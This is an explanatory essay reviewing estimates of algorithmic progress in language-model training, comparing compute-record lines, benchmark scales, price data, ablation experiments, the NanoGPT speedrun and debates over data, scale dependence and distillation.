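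Part of the gap may come from $E$, the loss that no amount of training removes. The experimental exponent describes only the part of the loss above $E$, whereas Ho and colleagues set $E$ to zero in their main formula. To fit the same data, a curve that falls towards zero needs a smaller exponent than one that levels off higher up. Ho and colleagues doubt that this matters, because including $E$ gave similar exponents and a halving time of 8.8 months. But that fit estimated $E$ at about zero for WikiText-103, so the exponents could hardly have changed. They think a more likely explanation is that their models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling laws look similar.

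Anson Ho replied to Whitfill in an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter. He accepted that the assumption of equal methods is "clearly false" and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks the compute requirement falls severalfold each year, partly because different approaches produce estimates of rapid progress. Most of these estimates use published models and could share the same bias, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

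Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers choose the method and the amount of compute. The retraining studies come close to this. At the level of AlexNet and the smallest GPT-2, they found algorithmic progress of about 1.6x to 1.7x a year, while the statistical studies found 2.5x to 2.7x. A moderate bias of the kind he describes would be enough to produce that difference, though the retraining studies covered only small models.

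## Tracking the least compute that reaches a given capability

Outside researchers can't afford to retrain models the size of GPT-4, and a fitted formula is only as good as its assumptions about how compute turns into performance. A third approach relies on records. A researcher chooses a score on a broad test of ability, lists the models that have reached it, and picks out each one that did so with less training compute than any model before it. The rate of progress is the slope of a line through these record-holders:

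$$\log_{10} C_{\min}(t) = a - s\,t$$

Here $C_{\min}$ is the least training compute known to have reached the score by date $t$ (measured in years), and $s$ is the number of orders of magnitude by which it falls each year. The annual reduction is therefore a factor of $10^s$, so $s = 1$ means a tenfold reduction each year, or a halving time of 3.6 months.

This slope measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that an earlier model already reached. Hernandez and Brown measured the same thing for AlexNet's score, but they trained the networks themselves.

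### One score level, worked through

Take the score of Qwen2.5-72B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the level to reach. The model has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. With 10% added for post-training, its compute comes to

$$1.1 \times 6 \times (72\times10^{9}) \times (18\times10^{12}) \approx 8.6\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It took about $7.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP to train and scored higher than the older model. The compute needed to reach that model's score had therefore fallen at least 11-fold, or about 47x a year.

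Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this pair to check a larger MIRI analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Two models can't establish a trend, and Scher chose these partly because both were among the most efficient models when they came out.

### Lines from 2x to 30,000x a year

For the main analysis, Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and corrected a few entries. The scores came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averaged ten benchmarks at the time. The models date from March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, to September 2025. Scher fitted a line at every fifth point on the index's scale.

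| Score to reach | Period covered | Record-holding models | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 7 | 16x |
| 10 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 3 | 70x |
| 15 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 6 | 11x |
| 20 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8 | 9x |
| 25 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 7 | 210x |
| 30 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 5 | 17x |
| 35 | January – September 2025 | 5 | 26x |
| 40 | January – September 2025 | 6 | 17x |
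| 45 | February – September 2025 | 6 | 30,000x |
| 50 | August – September 2025 | 2 | 2x |
| 55 | August – September 2025 | 2 | 11x |
| 60 | August – September 2025 | 2 | 6x |

The median line falls by 16x a year, a halving time of about three months. Scher also averaged the slopes using subjective weights, with zero weight on the three highest scores. That average is 57x a year, a halving time of about two months, and is the source of the 60x in the title. Much of the gap between the two results comes from the score of 45. Without it, the average with the same weights is about 25x a year.

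The line for 45 starts with Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The drop occurred because xAI had used far more compute than the score required, not because training became ten times as efficient in a week.

One critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, a very large model from Meta, accounted for the whole result, since both developers had probably used compute to make up for weaker methods. Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. The critic then withdrew the claim, but noted that removing only two models had still changed the average a lot. The line for 45 is still implausibly steep without Grok 3, at more than 3,000x a year.

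Scher then removed each record-holder in turn and refitted the lines. At a score of 20, which has the most record-holders, the result stayed between 8x and 33x a year. At 40 it ranged from 9x to about 17,000x. Scher points out that even the lowest values are often high, which is some evidence that the fast trend was not created by a few odd models, though the test gives much less support to any particular number.

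Selecting only record-holders also biases the estimate. A model whose compute is listed too low in the database is likely to become a record-holder and pull the line down, while one whose compute is listed too high usually drops out of the analysis, unless it was the first to reach the score. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200x a year because of a couple of wrong entries.

Missing models can also distort the slope. Many companies don't publish enough for anyone to estimate their training compute, so the first model on a line may not have been the first to reach that score. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may well have used less compute. Including it would make that line less steep. In most other cases, though, the critic expected missing models to make progress look too slow.

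### Benchmark training and longer answers

Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them for the tests, or because test questions leaked into the training data. Scher acknowledges both as important limitations. The index also includes tasks that require a model to use software tools, which hardly any developers trained models to do in 2023, so older models look worse on it than they did on the tests of their own time, and easier to match.

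The reasoning models raise a harder problem because Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting but counted only training compute, mostly from pre-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, while Qwen2.5-72B generated 8.5 million. Scher estimates that running the tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one, so this cost rose by about the same factor as training compute fell.

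However, price is a poor measure of compute here. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the newer model needed about $4\times10^{17}$ FLOP for its answers and the older one about $1.2\times10^{18}$. The newer model therefore did not make up for its lower training compute by using more compute to answer, although other pairs of models may differ.

Scher replies to the general objection by arguing that running costs are often too small to matter for catastrophic risks. In one study, a language model could develop a working cyberattack for about $24, so an attacker would mainly care whether a model can do it at all. The critic thought costs do matter for the economically useful work that current models do, and this seems right for most forecasts of AI's effects.

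MIRI expects the compute needed to reach a given capability to fall 20-fold overall in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. To make this testable, Scher took a DeepSeek model that had scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index with $3.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP and predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about $1.9\times10^{23}$. The critic predicted $3\times10^{23}$, a 13-fold fall. The two disagreed less about how far the compute would fall than about how much of the fall to call algorithmic progress. Scher also expected Artificial Analysis to change the tests in its index, which would make such predictions hard to score.

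### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one long scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assume that a model $m$ has a single capability $C_m$, and that a benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

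$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If one model has scores on tests 1 and 2 and another has scores on tests 2 and 3, the shared test puts all three on one scale, so researchers can compare models that have no test in common. Zero on this scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best available model has improved by about 0.55 units a year.

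To get a rate of algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues write capability as

$$C_m = k\ln F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is training compute, $k$ is the gain in capability from more compute, and $b$ (no longer a benchmark) is the quality of the methods. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$.

The main improvement on earlier statistical work is in how they estimate $k$. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, Ho and colleagues compared models only within a family, where the developer had used the same methods and data at several sizes. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta and with four models each:

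| Family used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Yearly rise in $b$ | Annual factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2x to 10x) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1x to 10x) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7x to 50x) |

The average $k$ is 0.168 and the corresponding rise in $b$ is 0.297, so the central estimate is $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$x a year. Estimates across the three families range from 1x to 50x a year. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result than of the others, but they found no good reason to exclude it.

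Other ways of estimating $k$ give substantially different rates of progress. Fitting one line to all models with known compute gives about 2.7x a year, which is probably too low because the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A regression on both compute and date gives 20x a year.

They also tried the record-holder method on their own capability scale. Across ten overlapping bands of capability, the annual factors ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. They put these results in an appendix because they considered the method unreliable. Scher objected that the main estimate relies on only twelve models for $k$, fewer than the record-holder method uses. This is a fair criticism of the sample, but it doesn't make the steepest lines more believable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth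 of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million. Extreme rates like this make the median a better summary than the mean.

The scale also provides some evidence about training targeted at benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared models' estimated capabilities on recent benchmarks that developers report with those on recent benchmarks they don't report. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the average $k$, 0.12 units corresponds to about a factor of two in training compute. Targeted training could therefore explain a small part of the measured progress, but not a factor of 16 every year.

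A simpler comparison holds compute fixed instead of the score. An essay for Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025 and trained with about the same compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The essay converts this improvement into an efficiency gain using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. Matching gpt-oss-20b's score through scaling alone would have taken about 30x to 3,000x more compute, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year over five years.

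The longer period makes this estimate less sensitive to release dates than the steepest record-holder lines, but it uses only one pair of models and one benchmark. OpenAI's methods improved between the models that define the relationship, so the estimate may overstate the benefit of compute and understate progress. The use of gpt-oss-20b could bias the estimate the other way, making progress look too fast, because it is a reasoning model and part of its advantage comes from working through the questions at greater length.

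### Why catching up can be faster than moving ahead

A forecaster who wants to know when a small company could reproduce today's best model needs the catch-up rate. Timeline models instead require an estimate of how much improved methods add to the capability of the best systems at a given level of compute. Nobody can observe this directly, because it depends on what older methods would have achieved at compute budgets where nobody tried them.

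Catching up is probably easier than reaching a capability first. Developers who come later know that the result is possible, and they may know how the first developer achieved it. They can also train on the existing model's output. And if the first developer used more compute than it needed, as xAI seems to have done with Grok 3, later developers can use much less without inventing anything.

However, if additional compute brings smaller and smaller gains at the frontier, a better method there may replace an enormous amount of compute. The gains clearly shrink for text prediction. Scher mentions this possibility but is unsure how quickly they shrink on practical tasks.

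The scale from *A Rosetta Stone* allows a rough check. Epoch AI (2026) puts the growth of frontier training compute at 5x a year since 2020. If $f$ is the annual factor for algorithmic progress at the frontier, the best models should improve each year by

$$k\,(\ln 5 + \ln f)$$

With $k = 0.168$ and the observed 0.55 units a year, $f$ is about 5. If $f$ were 60, better methods alone would add 0.69 units a year. That equals the full rate of improvement Ho and colleagues find after April 2024, when progress sped up, so growth in compute would have contributed nothing. This check depends on $k$, and the lower value from Llama 3.1 would allow a frontier rate of 60x after April 2024. But on the central numbers, 60x a year is too fast for the frontier, and a timeline model that used it would probably predict dates that are too early.

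In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho's own guess is about 10x a year once post-training is included. He sees the extreme slopes as a reason to trust the record-holder method less and to look mainly at its median.

### What prices can add

Prices are public even when training compute is secret, and the price of running a benchmark reflects the longer answers of reasoning models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token price available at the time. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. The main analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

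To separate the effect of algorithms from other causes, the paper looks at open-weight models. Any company can download these and sell access to them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The paper then divides the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices.

| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all models (90% interval) | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, hardware removed |
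|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3x (2.4x to 11.5x) | 4.6x | 3.2x |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x (5.3x to 25.9x) | 4.7x | 3.3x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7x (0.7x to 32x) | too few models | too few models |

They assume that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, so their hardware correction divides by 1.43. But according to the title of the source they cite, performance per dollar *improves* by 30%, which would mean dividing by 1.3. That would make the last column about 3.5x and 3.6x, a small change compared with the statistical uncertainty.

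The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by only 1.2x a year, less than hardware improvements alone would explain. They suggest that many developers have other goals, such as speed or different abilities. The rate also depends on the score, as it does for training compute. Across all models, prices fell by 31x a year in the highest GPQA Diamond score band and 1.7x in the lowest.

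Epoch AI found much faster price falls. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by 40x a year, and the price of reaching other milestones fell by between 9x and 900x a year. Its data run from April 2023 to March 2025 and measure the price per token. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens, the user saves nothing. Gundlach and colleagues think their figures are lower partly for this reason, and partly because their data start later and their sample is larger.

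None of these figures measures progress in training, because a developer can train a small model on much more data so that it costs less to run but no less to train. The 3x figure fits questions about running AI systems much better. Tadepalli's baseline of 2.5x a year starts from that figure but also uses three estimates from training, because the price data come from a few open models over a short period.

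For studying training, price data are most useful for testing whether newer models look efficient only because they use more reasoning tokens. Even when users pay for every one of those tokens, reaching a fixed score still gets several times cheaper each year. Scher treats the lower price-based rates as a small reason to expect catch-up in training to be slower than 20x to 60x.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on each benchmark rose 3x to 18x a year, because record scores required larger models and longer reasoning. Falling prices for existing capabilities therefore do little to help forecasters estimate what new ones will cost.

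## Experiments that isolate the sources of the gains

Fitted curves, compute records and prices can show how fast training has become more efficient, but not which inventions were responsible. To identify those, researchers have to train models with old and new methods and compare the results. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, to test whether the known inventions could account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from published models.

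### Removing one improvement at a time

Their first experiments were ablations, which measure what one component of a method contributes by removing it. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, tried at least three learning rates, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all the variants reached.

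| Newer component | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.9x |
| Rescaling signals before each layer's calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.9x |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.4x |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.2x |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling signals | Layer normalisation | 1.1x |
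| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05x |

Multiplying such gains gives too large a total. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro Transformer", with four components returned to older versions at once. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.4 times as efficient, but it was only 1.3 times as efficient. They attribute the gap to old parts working worse in a system designed around newer parts than in their original setting. They also found that the papers introducing a technique usually reported larger gains than later comparisons did.

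Before the transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time. At a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM. All the changes tested, including the switch to the transformer, therefore improved efficiency by a combined factor of less than ten.

For inventions that are hard to test in small models, they relied on other people's results. They credited the largest gain, about 2x, to the mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. A poor tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can increase the compute needed for training by 68%, but they left this out of their total because the evidence was too uncertain. They estimated that everything they had not tested would add less than another factor of ten. Their total is therefore less than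 100x, which leaves a factor of more than 220 unexplained.

### A gain that grows with the training run

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each design:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training removes. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improved faster as compute increased. If a transformer trained with compute $C$ has the same loss as an LSTM trained with $C_{\text{LSTM}}$, the two laws together give

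$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C} \propto C^{\,0.093/0.067-1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

Because the exponents differ, the ratio keeps growing with scale, which makes the switch to the transformer a scale-dependent gain.

The gain was 6.3x for a transformer trained with $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26x for one trained with $3\times10^{16}$ FLOP. A 30-fold increase in compute thus raised the gain by a factor of 4.1, or about 2.6 for every tenfold increase. The last three rows below continue at that rate.

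| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Compute the LSTM would need (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3x | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 26x | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁸ | 110x | 10²⁰ |
| 10²⁰ | 760x | 8 × 10²² |
| 10²³ | 14,000x | 10²⁷ |

Gundlach and colleagues' own curves separate slightly more slowly. They estimate a total gain of 21,400x, including mixture of experts, at $2\times10^{23}$ FLOP, which they take as the frontier of training compute in 2025.

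Part of this gain comes from correcting a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and increase the data only 1.9 times. The Chinchilla paper found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute this correction saves, assuming that Chinchilla's scaling law is correct. The formula gives a saving of only about 1.2 times at $10^{20}$ FLOP but about 7 times at $10^{23}$ FLOP.

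The 21,400x gain is the product of 846x for switching from the LSTM to a transformer trained by the 2020 rule, nearly 10x for correcting that rule, 2x for the mixture of experts, and about 1.3x for all the other changes together. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for about 90% of the total in orders of magnitude.

For 2012 to 2023, the paper's total is 6,930x, or 2.23x a year. The paper compares this with a rate of 2.83x a year for Ho and colleagues' estimate. But that estimate's total of 22,000x over the same eleven years is only about 2.5x a year, so the two results are closer than the quoted rates suggest. A revised version of the paper lowers its total to 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year.

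### Why one invention can look like steady progress

Suppose a developer switches from LSTMs to transformers and never improves its methods again, while its training runs grow tenfold every two years. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by a factor of 2.6 every two years, or about 1.6x a year, but stays the same relative to its first transformer. Gundlach and colleagues get a similar result when they project a fixed modern design forward. The design's efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x.

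Both rates are correct, but forecasters can easily misuse the faster one. If they multiply it by the growth in compute and then read the resulting performance off a transformer's scaling curve, they count the gains from larger runs twice, because the curve already includes them.

The faster rate also depends on compute continuing to grow. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), the research organisation Forethought compares the gain of 21,400x with the 155x that would have resulted if training runs had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Over the eight years from 2017 to 2025, the smaller gain gives a halving time of 13 months rather than about 7. Gundlach spreads the same 155x over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58x a year, a halving time of 18 months. Most of the 155x comes from the switch to the transformer, so anyone who expects no further invention of that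 size has reason to assume a much slower rate.

The implications for a future in which compute stops growing are less clear. This suggests that progress would be slower than the usual estimates, but Forethought points out that the past is also a worse guide if different inventions become useful at different scales. Inventions that were worthless in smaller models may be useful at today's scale, and researchers may find them more easily because the gains are larger. For example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM in a large enough training run.

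There is also a good objection to using scale dependence to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate. Their data include many models from after 2018, with various dates and amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a statistical fit should have been able to detect that. But they acknowledge that date and compute are hard to separate in their data, so scale dependence could still account for much of the rate they found, though nobody has shown that it does.

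### How far the curves can be extended

All of Gundlach and colleagues' training runs used less than about $10^{18}$ FLOP, and their LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$. They extrapolate the results to $10^{23}$ FLOP, five orders of magnitude beyond the largest transformer run and six beyond the largest LSTM run. Even the 26x figure appears to rely partly on the fitted curve, since an LSTM would need about $8\times10^{17}$ FLOP to match the transformer in that comparison. In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that the scale dependence could change with scale. He says the experiments were small because the team had little compute.

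Small errors in the exponents make a large difference when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed. The total gain for 2012 to 2023 then ranged from 485x to 35,860x, or roughly 1.8x to 2.6x a year. When they varied the gap without fixing that loss, the gain ranged from 17x to 2,160,000x. The narrower range is more reasonable because the wider one includes curves that no longer fit the experiments. The close match between their total and 22,000x is partly luck.

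The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers but hardly any time on LSTMs. If further improvements helped large LSTMs more than small ones, the difference between the slopes would shrink.

Earlier studies disagree. One study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. But an experiment on translation found little difference between pure transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids. Several other comparisons found that a change of method shifts a scaling curve without altering its slope.

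The remaining changes may also depend on scale. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern version. If that small difference is real and persists, it would more than double the modern version's advantage between $10^{15}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOP. Forethought cites two studies that found a growing advantage for mixtures of experts. One estimated 7x at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other 20x at $10^{20}$, both far above the 2x that Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

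### Progress at a fixed size

The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the training data and limits entrants in the main contest to about 124 million active parameters, so it shows what developers can achieve without larger models or better data. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) treats the speedrun's records as a cumulative series and tests whether AI systems can get from each record to the next. Because each entrant improves the whole existing recipe, the gains from successive records multiply to the true total even when the inventions overlap, which avoids the main problem with ablations.

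Gundlach's figure of about 1.6x a year at fixed data and model size closely matches the 1.58x a year he calculates from the LSTM and transformer experiments at about $10^{18}$ FLOP. He finds the match suspiciously close, and the two studies' estimates differ much more over the years they share. For 2019 to 2023, his experiments with Fogelson and others predict a gain of 2.85x, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77x. Part of the gap may come from spreading the speedrun gain evenly back to 2019, but he also thinks the earlier experiments probably missed some inventions.

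The speedrun shows no sign of a new scale-dependent invention. Most records improved on the previous one by a modest factor. Gundlach had an AI model classify the improvements and spot-checked the results; by that classification, changes to the network's design contributed more than any other category. When contestants applied the same improvements to models with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were similar or slightly smaller. A contest with fast, small training runs would probably not reward an invention that helps only in large ones, so the speedrun provides little evidence about the methods that companies use at the frontier.

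### The case for data

Scale dependence can't easily explain the fastest estimates. Ho's best guess of 10x a year would compound to a factor of a million over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024. He points out in the Epoch AI essay that the two designs don't differ nearly enough to account for that gain. He also notes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to attribute to methods that need larger runs. He thinks much of the unexplained progress comes from better data.

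In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a much larger collection that included a great deal of text generated by other models, with mathematics, code and questions similar to those in benchmarks. Nobody tests models on obscure forum posts from 2008, but Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would do better on them than Qwen3.

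Millidge also points to spending on human-labelled data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI companies as far as he could tell. This shows that developers value such data, but not how much compute it saves. Millidge admits that he is relying on experience and has no detailed evidence. As a direct test, he proposed training a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture on data from each of those years, using the same compute every time.

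Patel and Han ran a similar experiment in 2026, published as *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of them with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest text collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

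| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x |
| Training data | 12.0x | 1.51x |
| Both together | about 15x | 1.57x |

The separate gains multiply to 44x, but updating both at once yielded only about 15x (Patel and Han's 1.57x a year compounded over six years). The Retro Transformer result was similar. Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. That may be true of the scores, but forecasters still can't multiply the two compute savings to get the combined saving.

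The choice of tests also favours some kinds of data. The Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Its text may well be useful, but probably not for answering ordinary multiple-choice questions in English. A programming test could have ranked the collections differently.

Patel and Han doubt that data would be as dominant in larger models. A small model wastes much of its limited capacity on poor text, whereas a large one can absorb almost anything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute increased, until it was best not to filter at all. Many changes to model recipes instead help more at larger scales, because they keep very large training runs stable or make them affordable, and these benefits barely appear at $10^{19}$ FLOP. The experiment also left out synthetic text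 and expert-written examples, which are central to Millidge's argument. It is good evidence that choosing better web text matters for small models, but not much evidence about the rest of his claim.

Better data and more efficient architectures also tend to improve different measurements. Ho and colleagues' 22,000x figure is for text prediction, where better training data helps mainly if it resembles the test text. Millidge discusses benchmarks, where targeted data can help enormously. Architecture could therefore be the main source of progress in text prediction, and data the main source on benchmarks.

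Gundlach also distinguishes between having better data and using data well. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, with less than a tenth of the tokens the original is thought to have processed. But OpenAI had trained on the same text perhaps ten or more times, and fresh text would have taught the model more. Gundlach estimates that better text alone, with the quantity held fixed, saved a factor of 2 to 4. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

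### What distillation hides

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, can produce the largest apparent reductions in training compute. DistilBERT, an early example described in the Epoch AI essay, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute.

DistilBERT appears to reduce training compute by more than 30x if only its own training is counted. But it learns from BERT's outputs, so a developer who has to train BERT first needs 103% of the compute used to train BERT alone. Synthetic data generated by a larger model can also make the gain look bigger than it is if the larger model's training is left out.

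Distillation could make a series of small models look steadily more efficient without any new technique. In a discussion of inference costs, one commenter argued that distillation should bring only a single jump in efficiency, when developers first adopt it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the largest models, which serve as teachers, keep improving, and that a better teacher produces a better student of the same size. Like the transformer, distillation could therefore yield new gains for years if something else, in this case the quality of the teacher, keeps increasing.

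Distillation and synthetic data are unlikely to explain all of the gains. Ho notes that some studies that tried to exclude models trained with them still found very fast progress. He concludes that data and scale dependence both matter, but that neither fully explains the estimates.

### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes tried to combine all these sources in one account in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He says he wrote it quickly and has no experience training language models, and he revised it heavily after criticism.

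| Kind of progress | Examples | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Mixture of experts, better optimizers | Less than 10x since 2018, beyond the transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
| Longer inputs | Attention methods that need less memory | Important, but no number |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Lower-precision arithmetic, faster code | Perhaps 3x to 20x for a given setup, then a ceiling |
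| Data | Expert examples, filtering, distillation | Large on benchmarks, but no general number |
| New kinds of training and use | Human feedback, reasoning, images | Not expressed as efficiency |

For the core learning method, he allows 3x for mixtures of experts, 1.5x for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2x for inventions they left out. These multiply to 9x, which he rounds up to 10x. Over eight years, that is only about 1.3x a year.

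As a check, he applied the categories to the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. He suggested factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from tuning for the hardware and 8 from better data, which multiply to 600. He chose the factors to fit the total, so the exercise shows only that his account is possible. If hardware contributed the tenfold gain that Gundlach estimates, the other three factors would have to multiply to 60 instead of 100.

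Byrnes also disputes a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress is now about 4x a year. At that rate, training would become about 16,000 times as efficient in seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. For example, a company may buy more chips and find that its utilisation (the share of the chips' maximum speed that it uses) falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore it to 60%, the company might record a 1.5x algorithmic gain, even though utilisation is back where it started and the extra chips are already counted as growth in compute. The concern is reasonable, but Byrnes has no direct evidence that Amodei counted this way. One reader objected that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018. Byrnes replied that the rest of Amodei's account still implies a gain of at least 3,000x over those years.

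The first version of Byrnes's post suggested gains of up to 20x in the hardware category. Another critic challenged this figure more successfully, in a comment drafted largely by an AI model. Published training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30% and 55% of their chips' maximum speed, a difference of less than a factor of two. Byrnes now says that work in this category mostly keeps utilisation from falling as companies use more chips, and that 20x applies only when starting from a careless early setup.

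The same critic argued that the estimate for learning methods rests on tests of about six inventions, when the field has produced more than forty. One omitted invention, the optimizer Muon, might give a 2x gain by itself. Gundlach replied that his team had deliberately stopped at mid-2023 because the estimate they were trying to explain ended then. Byrnes raised his own figure from 3–5x to 10x, but his allowance for the missing inventions is still a guess. Other readers pointed out that experiments on small models could miss gains that appear only in large ones.

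The category for new kinds of training may also leave out measurable progress. If reasoning training lets a small model match a larger one, a researcher can express the benefit as a saving in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models gained the equivalent of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though their answers were more expensive. Byrnes's 1.3x a year therefore describes only part of software progress, and a forecaster who used it for the whole would underestimate that progress.

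Gopher, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2021, is the hardest case for any such breakdown. In the critic's comparison, it matched the HellaSwag scores of two public model families from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute, even though it followed the older rule for balancing model size and data. The critic saw no published technique that would explain the difference. Byrnes suspects that the data explains it, because DeepMind had about 2.1 terabytes of books, while the text collection used to train the other two contained about 0.1 terabytes. DeepMind may also have tuned its training better, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

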